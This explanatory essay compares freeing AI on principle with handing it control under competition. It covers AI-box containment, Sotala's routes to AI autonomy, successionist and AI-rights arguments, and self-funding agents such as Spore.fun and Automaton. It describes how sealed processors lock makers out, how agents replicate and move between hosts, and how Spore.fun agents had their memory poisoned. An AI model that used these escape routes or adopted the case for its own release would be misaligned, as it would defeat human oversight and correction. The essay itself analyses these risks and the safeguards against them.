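# AI freed on principle and AI given control under competition: which safeguards work against each

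## What is the difference between freeing an AI on principle and handing it control to keep up?

An AI system's autonomy is its power to act and use resources without a human approving each step or being able to stop it easily. Autonomy comes in degrees. A chatbot that drafts an email for someone else to send has almost none. An AI agent, a system that works through a long task by using software tools, has more if it can also send the email, pay an invoice and rent a server. Most agents still run on an operator's account, though, and stop if the operator stops paying. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper about agents that could cover their own costs, points out that a human operator supplies the computing power and tools that today's systems need.

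Some people give AI systems autonomy because they believe it is right. Others would rather keep control, but hand it over because they expect to lose to rivals who hand over theirs. The two cases can look the same from outside, with a capable system at work and nobody in charge of it. The reason still matters, because a safeguard that works on the second group may have no effect on the first.

### The hope of confinement

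For a long time the standard answer to the dangers of a very capable AI was to confine it. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good wrote that the first machine to surpass people at every intellectual task would be the last invention they need ever make, so long as it was docile enough to explain how to control it. Eric Drexler, best known for work on nanotechnology, later proposed physically confining such machines or binding them with rules, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge rejected this proposal in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Within some years of their own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that also led to their release. He also thought that any rules strict enough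 to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and that human competition would then favour the unrestricted one.

Most later work took up the argument about the locked house, which concerns the machine, rather than the argument about rules, which concerns the people who own it. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed proposals for managing the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above the human level across a wide range of tasks. One proposal was to ask the system only questions that a human could in principle answer unaided. Others were to wipe its memory after each job, or to leave tempting resources in forbidden places and watch whether it tried to take them. Perfect confinement would prevent operators from even observing the system, and a system that may only answer questions is less useful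 than one that acts. Sotala and Yampolskiy still thought confinement worth developing as a first line of defence, especially as cheap ready-made software, though they worried that it would give research teams a false sense of security.

*AI Boxing*, on the AI Alignment Forum, describes the AI-box experiment, a game in which one person plays an AI and tries to persuade a human gatekeeper to let it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who invented the game, played the AI in the first two games and won both. Players have mostly kept the logs private, so the games are weak evidence.

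The gatekeeper in that game wants to keep the box shut, and nearly all of this literature assumes the same of its keepers. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) is about testing by "prudent" research teams. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) does flag this assumption when it criticizes Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which work only if programmers are willing as well as able to build them in. Sotala's 2016 blog post *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* makes the general objection that confinement presupposes builders who want it. If one careful group builds an AI and contains it, that helps little when another group later builds one and frees it on purpose.

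### Sotala's list

Why would anyone do that? The 2015 survey had already given several reasons. Sotala's 2016 post arranged them into a list, and a follow-up from 2018, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, added criminals and terrorists. The full list of ways for an AI to gain autonomy runs as follows:

1. It escapes, by manipulating people or by exploiting a technical weakness.
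2. People release it voluntarily:
   - for economic benefit or under competitive pressure;
   - for criminal or terrorist purposes;
   - for ethical or philosophical reasons;
   - out of desperation;
   - out of confidence, either that it is too weak to do harm or that it shares human values.
3. It stays formally confined but is in control in practice.

Sotala's point was that these are alternatives. Blocking one of them leaves the rest open.

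Two of the entries matter most when choosing between safeguards. *Ideological release* means giving an AI autonomy because one believes doing so is right or good, regardless of what rivals do. *Competitive delegation* means giving an AI autonomy because rivals are doing so or might, and holding back would mean losing to them.

Escape differs from ideological release and competitive delegation because no human decides on it. Most of the experiments study escape. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, and called loss of control "weakly plausible" on that evidence. They meant that the studies offer some support but have serious flaws as measurements, not that the danger is small. They deliberately excluded cases in which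 people hand over control, so their verdict does not apply to ideological release or competitive delegation.

Criminals who release an AI want harm or gain, and security services already have plenty of experience with such people. Desperation is a stranger motive, and Sotala takes an example of it from the economist James Miller. Someone near death, or on the losing side of a war, might free a dangerous AI because a small chance of rescue beats near-certain death. Threats of punishment would hardly move such a person, but a change of circumstances would. Confidence in an AI is a belief about facts, which Sotala allows may be correct, so a team that releases a system because its tests look good should change its mind when the tests look bad.

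An AI that is formally confined but has control in practice is the hardest case to separate from the others. Sotala imagines an AI that officially only advises a corporation, but its advice has never been wrong, so no employee will risk their job by going against it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) treats such cases as "passive" loss of control, and notes that competitive pressure can lead companies or governments to delegate more than they would otherwise choose. So delegation under competition will often lead to this kind of control, but trust in the machine or the wish to avoid blame could also produce it in an organization with no rivals.

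### The counterfactual test

A single question separates most cases: would the actor still do it if every rival verifiably stopped?

At a hypothetical trading firm, a human dealer approves every large order that the firm's AI proposes. Two rivals drop the same rule. Their orders reach the market sooner, and within a year the firm has lost a third of its clients. The partners reluctantly let the AI trade alone. If a regulator could show, from records nobody can fake, that every rival had brought its dealers back, the partners would bring theirs back too. The firm is a *competitor*, meaning a firm, laboratory or state that would keep more human control if it could be sure its rivals would too.

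Suppose a programmer at an AI laboratory believes that the company's best model is a person and that confining it is slavery. The programmer plans to copy the model to rented machines, give it money and make sure nobody can switch it off. If every other laboratory verifiably stopped, the programmer's reason would be just as strong, because the model would still be captive. A programmer who would go ahead despite severe personal consequences, such as prison, is a *committed idealist*. One who shares the belief but would back down to avoid losing a career is not committed in this sense, and ordinary penalties might be enough to deter them.

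Some academic philosophers hold premises similar to the programmer's. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales argues that making AIs that want to serve would impair their autonomy, meaning their capacity to govern themselves, and that this counts morally against making them, though other reasons could outweigh it. Bales presumes that the worry does not apply to present systems, and an argument against creating such servants does not amount to a case for freeing them. Other people who would free AIs start from successionism, the view that AI may or should replace humanity as the leading form of life.

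The word "verifiably" matters because, if the trading firm's rivals had only promised to stop, the partners might well have carried on out of distrust rather than principle. A competitor who ignores an unverified agreement has therefore not failed the test.

An actor who would carry on even if every rival stopped may be motivated by profit rather than principle. Sotala's entry for "economic benefit or competitive pressure" covers two motives that this test separates. If the partners would have let the AI trade alone anyway because dealers are expensive, they would carry on without rivals, but not on principle. This is probably common. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), which deals with agents that even the people who deployed them cannot control, gives earning money as the reason for setting them up. A fine or a tax changes how profitable that is. The test therefore identifies competitors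 fairly well, but finding the idealists among everyone else also requires asking why they would carry on. Outsiders can rarely observe the answer to either question directly. A laboratory head who blames the race may be sincere, or may simply want to build the system.

### How the two routes differ in practice

One person with access to a capable model is enough for an ideological release. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) argue more generally that when many parties hold a dangerous technology, the least cautious of them may decide the outcome for all. Suppose 1,000 people can copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and each independently has a one in 1,000 chance of releasing them. The probability of at least one release is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Cutting each person's chance to one in 10,000 still leaves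 it near 10%. Competitive delegation takes at least two parties, since each hands over control in response to the others. As more of them verifiably stop, the pressure on the rest should ease. Even so, Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that a single nation's refusal to cooperate might be enough for catastrophe.

Freeing an AI is a single act that could be finished in a day, whereas firms and armed forces tend to hand over trading and weapons decisions over years, one upgrade at a time. A freed AI would not necessarily become powerful quickly, because it would still have to find computing power and money.

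Competitive delegation is also easier to detect in advance. Companies advertise their automation and armies publish plans for it, though outsiders may miss the point at which human approval becomes a formality. A programmer who wants to free an AI on principle has every reason to hide the plan until it is done. Sotala and Yampolskiy observe that cutting-edge research tends to need large investments, which even modest surveillance might detect. But someone who copies an existing model avoids that expense.

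Freeing an AI can be impossible to undo. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and its publisher cannot recall the copies. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes a newer way to make an AI's release irreversible. An agent generates its own cryptographic keys inside a sealed part of a processor, where nobody, including the person who deployed it, can extract them, inspect the agent's state or sign in its place. The paper's example is Spore.fun, launched in 2024, whose agents hold their own wallets, issue digital tokens to cover their costs and create successor agents. A firm that hands an AI control to keep up with competitors can in principle reverse each step, but the combined steps may be hard to reverse. Sotala's 2018 post sketches a gradual takeover in which people know that letting AIs run things is risky, but by then have built too much around them to reverse course.

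### Safeguards, and a claim about them

Five kinds of safeguard are on offer.

- Agreements: rivals promise one another to keep humans in control, ideally with checks that each is doing so.
- Laws: a state forbids certain ways of handing over control, or sets conditions on them, and penalises those who break the rules.
- Access control: rules and security decide who may use, copy or alter a powerful model.
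- Compute governance: governments or companies use their control over chips and data centres to see or limit who trains and runs powerful AI.
- Technical containment: engineering limits what an AI can do or reach, whether in the model itself, in its operator's systems or in the services it depends on.

Earlier work has also matched remedies to motives. The 2023 overview by Hendrycks and colleagues places the deliberate unleashing of AIs, by ideologues among others, under malicious use, and recommends restricted access and legal liability for developers. For a race in which competitors cede control to AI, it recommends safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a similar split for national security. It relies on threats of mutual sabotage to restrain the superpowers, and on secure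 chips and weights to keep AI from rogue actors. Its rogue actors are terrorist groups and small pariah states, a category that only loosely covers a well-meaning programmer who frees an AI, although the paper lists "ideological leaks" among the hard problems of information security.

The claim to test is that agreements and laws work mainly on competitors and have little effect on committed idealists. The reasoning is that a verified agreement gives competitors the assurance they want, that they won't lose by holding back, but offers committed idealists nothing.

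Both halves of this claim are open to dispute. Vinge argued that laws would not stop even competitors, because the advantages of automation are so great that forbidding it merely ensures that someone else gets there first. But a commenter on the LessWrong copy of Sotala's 2018 post, apparently Sotala himself, suggests that some kind of regulation might deal with corporations that turn their daily business over to AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy lend some support to the claim about idealists, because they expect regulation to fail if developers privately regard it as a nuisance and follow only its letter. However, the liability that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would fall on the company that builds the model, not on the employee who wants to free it. Such a law might stop even a programmer who disregards it, if the company takes it seriously enough to guard the weights.

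## Who wants to free AI on principle, and what would change their minds?

People who would free an AI on principle have different reasons. Some regard AI as humanity's rightful heir. Others think people owe freedom to any AI with interests of its own. Many blockchain developers object to a company or state being able to shut an AI down. Some people in and around the AI labs expect that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would govern better than people do.

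These convictions differ in urgency. Someone who thinks today's chatbots suffer has a reason to act now. Someone who wants a worthy successor to humanity may think nothing built so far qualifies, and may even want AI labs to slow down.

### AI as humanity's heir

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec gave successionism a lasting image by describing intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. In *Robot* (1999), he wrote that we should give these children every advantage and "bow out" once we have nothing left to contribute. Parents expect their children to outlive them, and few regard that as a defeat. Moravec thought ordinary business competition would bring about most of the change, so he didn't need to ask anyone to free an AI deliberately.

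Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, was much gloomier. In *The Artilect War* (2005) he predicted that humanity would split over whether to build "artilects", machines with godlike intellects, and that the dispute would end in a war that killed billions. His Cosmists want to build artilects even though they accept that the machines might exterminate humanity. His Terrans would fight to prevent it. The Cosmists fit the definition of committed idealists almost exactly, though they exist mostly in his forecast. Warnings about danger would not move them, because they already accept it. They might reconsider if they came to think that an artilect would have no experiences at all, since the sacrifice would then be for no one. They would also need something like a national research programme, which is hard to hide.

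Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, makes the case in milder terms. He told the writer David A. Price that AIs resemble children, and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn a child off. In the same interview, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he said, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA." He wants to preserve human understanding and consciousness, which he said in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) "can go on without meat humans".

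Sutton also thinks succession is inevitable. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that no single body speaks for humanity, that researchers will figure out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will eventually gain power. If governments verifiably acted together, his argument for inevitability would lose its first premise, although he could still think succession desirable.

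The comparison with children is weaker than it looks, because parents do restrain their children and a child who grows up badly cannot kill everyone else's children. Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, told Jacobin that people with such views want to play dice with humanity's future, and that he thought this "should be criminalized".

In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026), a former believer, explains why the idea appeals. He borrows a scheme from the physicist Max Tegmark, in which most organisms are stuck with the behaviour evolution gave them, humans can learn new behaviour but cannot redesign their bodies, and machines could eventually change both. It is hard to dispute that nothing in physics requires humans to remain the most capable things on Earth. But this gives nobody a duty to step aside, because greater ability does not normally entitle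 anyone to what others have.

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, has done more than most successionists to state the conditions an AI successor must meet. His "worthy successor" is an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that one would gladly have it decide the future of life instead of humanity. It must be conscious, so a system that outdid every scientist but experienced nothing would fail his test. It must also keep opening up new powers and forms of life, a capacity he calls "potentia". Shapiro reads him as saying that people have a moral duty to create such a being and then step aside.

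Faggella has reasons to oppose releasing AI now. He has argued that an arms race would probably produce an unworthy successor, and has called for international coordination. A treaty that slowed the race would give him something he wants, which counts against the claim that agreements offer idealists nothing. But his support would last only until he judged that a system met his conditions for a worthy successor. There is no accepted test for machine consciousness, so a less patient follower could decide that a chatbot met them after one moving conversation.

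The journalist Sigal Samuel, who wrote about the movement for Vox in 2026, criticizes it on different grounds. On the podcast The Gray Area, she discussed how it borrows old religious ideas of salvation and transcendence, and why worshipping AI is dangerous. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a 2025 essay about why the belief spreads, makes the related argument that thinking about AI risk is painful, and that a person can escape the pain by deciding that replacement would be heroic or at least unavoidable. People can believe true things for comfort, so this doesn't make successionism false, but it does suggest that some believers would respond better to signs that replacement can still be avoided than to an argument about machine minds.

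### Musk's "biological bootloader"

Elon Musk tweeted on 3 August 2014 that he hoped humans were not just a biological bootloader, the small program that starts a computer, loads the main system and is then no longer needed, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. He added that this was unfortunately looking more and more likely (quoted in Spanish in Alvy's *Superinteligencias futuras*, 2015).

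In October 2026 Musk seemed to have changed his mind. He wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects the reactions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought Musk's ultimate goal was finally clear. Dean Ball of OpenAI took the post to be about a successor species, and added that Musk had lately suggested AI models have moral patienthood, meaning that what happens to them matters for their own sake. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) more cautiously described Musk as recasting his old warning as a possible success while still worrying about safety.

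The post supports the cautious reading better, because Musk named one way for a bootloader to succeed but did not say that people should die out or that anyone should release anything. He distanced himself further from those views in a December podcast interview, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026). He declined to reduce humanity to a bootloader and put the chance that superintelligence destroys all or nearly all of humanity above zero. He also predicted that some people would end up worshipping superintelligence.

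Musk argued on engineering grounds that civilization should keep humans as a backup, because they have a long record of surviving on Earth and nobody has yet shown digital superintelligence to be reliable. If that were his only objection, a long enough record of reliable machines would remove it. But his posts are unclear, and his conduct is poor evidence of his convictions because he also runs an AI company.

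### Is "successionism" too narrow a word?

Samuel defines AI successionists as people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and think it wrong to suppress AI, or even to align it with human values. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Torres (2026) quotes this definition and objects to the label, which the Swedish statistician Olle Häggström has also used in writing about people who welcome the end of humanity. Torres thinks the label obscures a larger group. Many people in Silicon Valley reject the idea of autonomous machines displacing humanity, and would rather become posthuman themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres thinks this would also end the biological species.

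Torres allows that a person could want posthumans to exist alongside ordinary humans, but finds the hope implausible because posthumans would have no reason to keep people who were useless to them and used up resources. This is a prediction about what would happen, but Torres sometimes accuses others of wanting it to happen. One example Torres gives is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that digital minds might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits, and that this carries risks. He has not said that biological humans should die out, and Torres concedes that he probably never would.

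Samuel's narrow sense of "successionist" is more useful for choosing safeguards, though Torres is right that it leaves out a good deal if the question is whether biological humans have a future. Someone who hopes an AI will upload their mind needs it to follow instructions, and so has a strong reason to keep it under control that a successionist in Samuel's sense lacks.

### AI as a captive

The argument for liberating AI starts from a comparison with slavery, which the philosopher Sven Nyholm developed in 2022 and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarizes. Self-control is usually good, but control over someone else usually isn't, so if some AIs count as someone, certain kinds of control over them may be wrong even when the controllers are kind and the work is useful. People can accept this argument without believing in human obsolescence. The philosopher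 Vacek replied in 2023 that limited but considerable control over AIs would still be desirable.

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which may offer a way to resolve the disagreement. By that definition, humanity could keep control of what it cares about, such as its food supply, without directly controlling every AI system. Someone who thinks AIs deserve freedom might accept limits that protect such things, just as free people accept that they may not walk into a power station. Whether anyone could build such limits around a very capable AI is a separate question.

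What would change a liberationist's mind depends on where they think moral standing comes from. If they think it comes from consciousness or the capacity to suffer, good evidence that a model has neither should persuade them, though such evidence is unlikely soon. The philosopher David Gunkel, author of *Robot Rights* (2018), rejects that view. He argues that people do not check each other for consciousness before treating each other decently, and that moral standing grows out of people's relationships with others, so a laboratory finding about a model's inner workings would not answer him. But his main aim is to show that the question of robot rights deserves serious consideration, which is much weaker than calling for someone to copy a company's model onto a rented server.

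Campaigners for chatbots have so far asked for fairly modest things. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested under the slogan "keep4o", and the company restored it for paying customers within days. Many of the protesters wanted a companion back and made no claim about its rights. The United Foundation of AI Rights, which a Texas businessman founded that year with a chatbot he called Maya, by contrast campaigns for AI rights. It opposes deletion and forced obedience, arguing that some AIs might be conscious even if most are not. Campaigners who fear deletion can get part of what they want without AI being freed. In November 2025, for instance, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

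People motivated by liberation are therefore the most likely to want to act now, because if an AI is already suffering, waiting for better science prolongs that suffering. They also tend to care about a particular model. A user devoted to a commercial chatbot would need that model's weights, which are on the company's servers. Even then, taking a copy would free only the copy, and the original would go on working as before.

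### An off switch that no one holds

Decentralists care more about who commands an AI than about what it is. In *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) studied people who deploy agents on blockchains and in sealed processors, where the agent holds the keys to its own money. They emailed known builders and asked for referrals, then interviewed 13 people, mostly developers and founders, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They also analysed ten recorded talks and panels, eight of them from a 2025 summit on AI agents and the Ethereum blockchain, where the speakers included Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin.

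Trust, in several forms, was the main motive. "AIs are not going to trick people like humans do," said a developer at a cloud provider. A second developer pointed out that when an agent holds the keys, no human can suddenly sell off the assets and leave investors with nothing. Others distrusted any system in which one company could edit or manipulate the agent. The creator of a social app liked that an agent keeps carrying out the policy as people come and go, without anyone having to wake at three in the morning to sign a transaction.

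Only some of these people's motives are principled. Nearly all of them make their living in the industry, and a fund is easier to sell if its manager cannot steal the money. Their distrust of concentrated power is a matter of principle, and it has a respectable history in politics. It applies to AI because a government that can switch off every AI can also switch off the ones its opponents use.

The interviewees had plenty of doubts of their own:

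- It is technically very hard to prove that an agent has shut down for good and will not start up again.
- Attackers can poison an agent's memory. In the Spore.fun experiment they flooded one agent's Twitter feed with posts about "Betty's token" until it treated the token as its own.
- Agents cannot feel punishment, and the law does not recognize them as persons. One developer thought that the team would remain legally responsible because it kept the agent running, even though someone else had launched the agent's coin.
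- An agent might adopt harmful goals. The developer who raised this compared the situation to keeping nuclear codes in a vulnerable database.

Hu and colleagues describe the result as a dilemma, because nobody can stop a faulty agent without a kill switch, but adding one puts a human back in charge. Several builders had already found ways to avoid it. A developer on Spore.fun described a rule under which the server automatically stops running any agent whose market value has fallen for two weeks. The app's creator suggested a group of people who could jointly freeze an agent, and Buterin's formula was AI as the engine and humans as the steering wheel. These people object to one party having sole control of the switch. A switch that needs the consent of several independent parties might satisfy many of them, and a large loss caused by a hijacked agent would probably persuade more.

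To act, decentralists need only an open-weight model, rented space on a sealed processor and enough cryptocurrency to pay for it. They aren't waiting for any condition to be met. Hu and colleagues report that people have already deployed thousands of such agents, though many still depend on ordinary online services and, according to one developer, would collapse if those services cut them off. The interviewers asked about motives, obstacles and risks, so the answers don't show how much anyone would sacrifice to keep an agent running.

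### Rule by a superintelligence

Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, uses "handoverism" for the belief that humanity should give ultimate control of its future to an all-powerful AI. The essayist Scott Alexander has defended a conditional version. He wrote that if a superintelligence had godlike intelligence and benevolence, people would need only ask it to "arrange the universe as you see fit". Zhou (2026) quotes this passage with dismay in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*.

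Human governments start wars and let people die of curable diseases. If an AI ruler really were wiser and kinder than any of them, people would die needlessly every year that humans stayed in charge, and those who insisted on human rule would have to justify the deaths. This argument for freeing AI depends entirely on the AI being that wise and kind. Alexander helped write Plan A, a proposal to give scientists the time and resources to solve the alignment problem, that is, to make an AI's goals reliably match human intentions. As Torres describes the plan, humanity willingly hands over power to trustworthy, "virtuous" AIs. The plan rules out freeing AI today. Someone who holds this view should change their mind if the alignment research failed, or if a system that had passed every test turned out to have been deceiving its testers.

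One objection would remain even if alignment succeeded completely. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) complains that even optimistic visions of the future leave little room for human self-determination. Nobody could remove a ruling AI, however kind and competent it was. People who value governing themselves for its own sake will not give that up for better results, so the two sides disagree about values on this point, and no experiment will settle the disagreement.

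Teslo also met a researcher at a large AI laboratory who expects permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI. The researcher said he would have preferred another outcome, but nobody could now stop superintelligence, and this was much better than everyone dying. He reasons like someone who would give AI control under competition, though he sounds like someone who would free it on principle. Evidence that the laboratories can stop would remove his stated reason for accepting machine rule.

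Anyone who wants a superintelligence to rule needs one, along with either the cooperation of governments or the means to override them. A lone programmer with a stolen copy of one of today's models could not do this. The plan requires large institutions, which laws and treaties can govern.

### How many believe it, and how many would act?

The available estimates are rough, and none comes from a random sample. Williams reports an estimate by Teslo that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports handing over control, with even more support inside the AI companies. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, recalled in 2023 that of the AI professionals he had talked to about human extinction, over 5% thought it morally acceptable and about another 5% thought it would be good. In *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, the journalist describes a smaller group of AI builders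 with "successionist-lite" views, who do not mind or would even prefer a future run by AIs. In the largest survey of AI researchers, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 respondents in 2023 how likely human extinction was, but not whether it would be bad.

The estimates also count different beliefs. Someone can support an eventual handover to a proven, benevolent AI and still want every model locked up until then. Most of Teslo's 30 to 40% may hold something like Alexander's view, and it would be a mistake to treat them as potential thieves of model weights. Landymore's headline, *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, similarly treats people who could accept humanity's replacement as people who hope for its destruction.

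The general public is less keen. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that when Blue Rose Research polled slightly more than 2,000 Americans about Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia, they did not find those visions desirable. The poll matters to anyone who hopes to hand control to AI with the public's consent, though an idealist who plans to act alone does not need public support.

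Far fewer people act on a radical belief than hold it. Suppose that 2,000 people at the leading laboratories can reach the weights of a powerful model, that 5% of them think it ought to be free, and that one in 50 of those would risk prison to free it. That leaves two people. There would be four if twice as many people held the belief, or if something made the same believers twice as willing to act, such as a rumour that the company was about to delete the model. Nobody has measured how willing believers are to act, and an opinion poll would be a poor way to find out, because anyone seriously planning a release has good reason to lie.

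## What happens when someone deliberately sets an AI system loose?

Since 2024, at least three projects (Truth Terminal, Spore.fun and Automaton) have tried to give AI systems their own money and public presence. None involved stolen weights or a leading laboratory's secret model. Somebody could still stop the system in all three, though often not the person a casual observer would expect.

### Truth Terminal

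Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and independent researcher from Wellington, New Zealand, put the chatbot Truth Terminal online in June 2024. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he built it on an open-source Llama model and trained it further through conversations with a modified version of Anthropic's Claude Opus. It had limited freedom to post on X, where it published jokes, manifestos and theories about how ideas spread. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. That October, a cryptocurrency token inspired by its posts appeared, which traders valued at $1 billion at its peak.

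Sources differ on how much of this the bot did. Hu and Rong (2025) write in *Spore in the Wild* that Truth Terminal issued the token itself, whereas Hu and colleagues credit its fans. The second version is more likely, because the bot could only produce text and so could neither create nor trade tokens, according to IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal*. The same article quotes a post in which Ayrey says that he manages the bot's wallet until a trust or similar body can take over. Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* that Ayrey also arranged a private sale of the bot's holdings in another token, on condition that the tokens be "held responsibly". Ayrey thus acts as the bot's guardian, and in that role he can also close the account.

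Ayrey's purpose is closer to principle than to profit, though it is also artistic. He asks the bot what it wants and tries to do it. The BBC's *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025) reports that in October 2025 he was setting up a non-profit foundation to secure the bot's autonomy until governments give AIs legal rights. He doesn't believe everything the bot writes. "Truth Terminal claims to be sentient, but it claims a lot of things," he told the BBC, adding that it had also claimed to be a forest.

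### How a sealed processor locks out the maker

Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* criticizes Truth Terminal because observers could not tell whether a human was choosing its posts. It describes an alternative, a bot called TEE_HEE, whose makers could prove that they had given up control of its accounts. Promising to forget a password would not have proved this, because people cannot forget on purpose.

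The proof depends on a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated part of a processor. The owner of an ordinary computer can read or change anything in its memory. But when a program runs in a trusted execution environment, nothing else on the machine can read or change its memory, and neither can someone with an administrator's password. Even the operating system is locked out. So an agent's maker can't secretly edit the program while it is running, and can't learn the keys and passwords the agent generates there unless the program sends them out.

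Outsiders can check all this through *remote attestation*. The processor issues a certificate containing the program's fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the program. The certificate's signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Anyone can compute the fingerprint of the published program and compare it with the one in the certificate. If they match, that exact program is running in genuine sealed hardware, and the program's maker has no more access to the keys than a stranger does.

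The seal protected TEE_HEE's secrets, but Nous Research admitted that its team could cut the power to the one machine that ran the bot. The team had also programmed the bot to reveal its credentials after seven days, and its language model ran on an outside service. So a maker who is locked out can still destroy an agent without being able to correct it or take back its money. Even destroying it gets harder if the agent runs on other people's machines. Hu and Rong describe online markets where strangers rent out spare computing power for cryptocurrency, which would let an agent move from one host to another.

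### Spore.fun

Phala Network, a company that rents out sealed computing of this kind, launched Spore.fun on 25 December 2024. Each AI agent issued its own meme coin, a token that people buy mostly as a joke or a gamble. The agent promoted the coin on X and paid for its server from the proceeds. If the coin's market value reached $500,000, the agent could produce offspring with slightly altered settings. If the coin did not reach that value within a set period, such as two weeks, the agent shut itself down. The rules allowed only AIs to create further AIs.

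Phala presented the project as a way to let AI evolve without human intervention and thereby help bring about artificial general intelligence. The project was also good advertising for Phala's servers.

Hu and Rong followed the experiment from January to April 2025. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, traced transactions on the blockchain and interviewed two of the developers. The agents earned money, paid for servers and copied themselves as designed. The original produced two new agents, Adam and Eve, and the next three generations had six, four and one agents. By 18 May 2025 all 13 descendants were gone, and only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

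Other traders were the biggest threat to the agents. People and bots known as snipers watched for new coins and bought up the supply the moment an agent launched one, leaving little for ordinary buyers. The developers rewrote the launch procedure twice to protect the agents, although the project's rules allowed humans only to watch.

Adam and Eve ran identical code, but within two weeks Adam was publishing posts that rejected any human say in the design of its offspring, while Eve's posts welcomed it. Hu and Rong attribute the split to chance and the different conversations stored in each agent's memory, and see no sign of conscious choice. This is a small case, but it matters for any deliberate release because reading all of an agent's code may not be enough to predict how it will behave after two weeks of contact with strangers.

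The developers kept a kill switch throughout. In practice, X could also cut the agents off by suspending their accounts, which sealed hardware could not prevent. X limits each account to 2,400 posts a day, requires a verified phone number from accounts that use its developer tools, and banned "inauthentic" accounts in April 2025.

### Automaton

In February 2026 Sigil Wen announced what he said was the first AI that could cover its own costs, improve itself and make copies of itself with no human involved. Conway Research's *Automaton*, the project's public code and description, is a program that wraps around an existing language model. A person writes the first instruction. After that the agent has its own cryptocurrency wallet and can rent servers, register web addresses, edit most of its own code, and start and fund copies of itself. As its money runs down, it switches to a cheaper model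 and drops nonessential tasks, and it stops when its balance reaches zero.

Wen's stated reason is that AI systems can think but cannot act. According to the project's description, "The most intelligent system ever built cannot buy a $5 server." TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview with him, reports that he sees payment without human permission as what AI autonomy has been missing. As with Spore.fun, belief is hard to separate from business, because automatons are meant to be customers of Wen's hosting service, Conway Cloud.

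Wen's company can also stop any automaton hosted on Conway Cloud, because it runs the machines. The commands that the project lists for an agent's creator show the agent's status, print its logs and add money, but none of them stops it. Most of the models offered on Conway Cloud come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which could refuse to serve an automaton.

Wen announced far more than the project has documented since. The project's description gives no figures for how many automatons cover their costs. A public directory of AI agents, in which every automaton registers itself, provides some indirect evidence. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined that directory up to 13 May 2026 and found that on Base, the blockchain that automatons use, only 15% of registered agents had a valid file and at least one working service. Most of the registrations were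 placeholders. The directory also lists many other kinds of agent, so the figure for automatons may be higher or lower.

### Buterin's objection

Vitalik Buterin of Ethereum replied to Wen on X, "Bro, this is wrong." EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* describes his two complaints.

One of Buterin's concerns was the "feedback distance" between humans and AIs, meaning how long it takes for people to judge and correct what an AI is doing. If a person reads each draft before it goes out, the distance is short. An agent that earns, spends and rewrites itself for months may drift a long way before anyone notices. Buterin pointed out that AI already produces a lot of "slop" instead of solving useful problems, and he expects a longer feedback distance to make this worse. As AI becomes more capable, the same drift could do far more damage.

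He also complained that such agents are not really sovereign, because a few large companies own the models they depend on. The two complaints are compatible, since Anthropic could cut off an automaton even if nobody is checking what it does.

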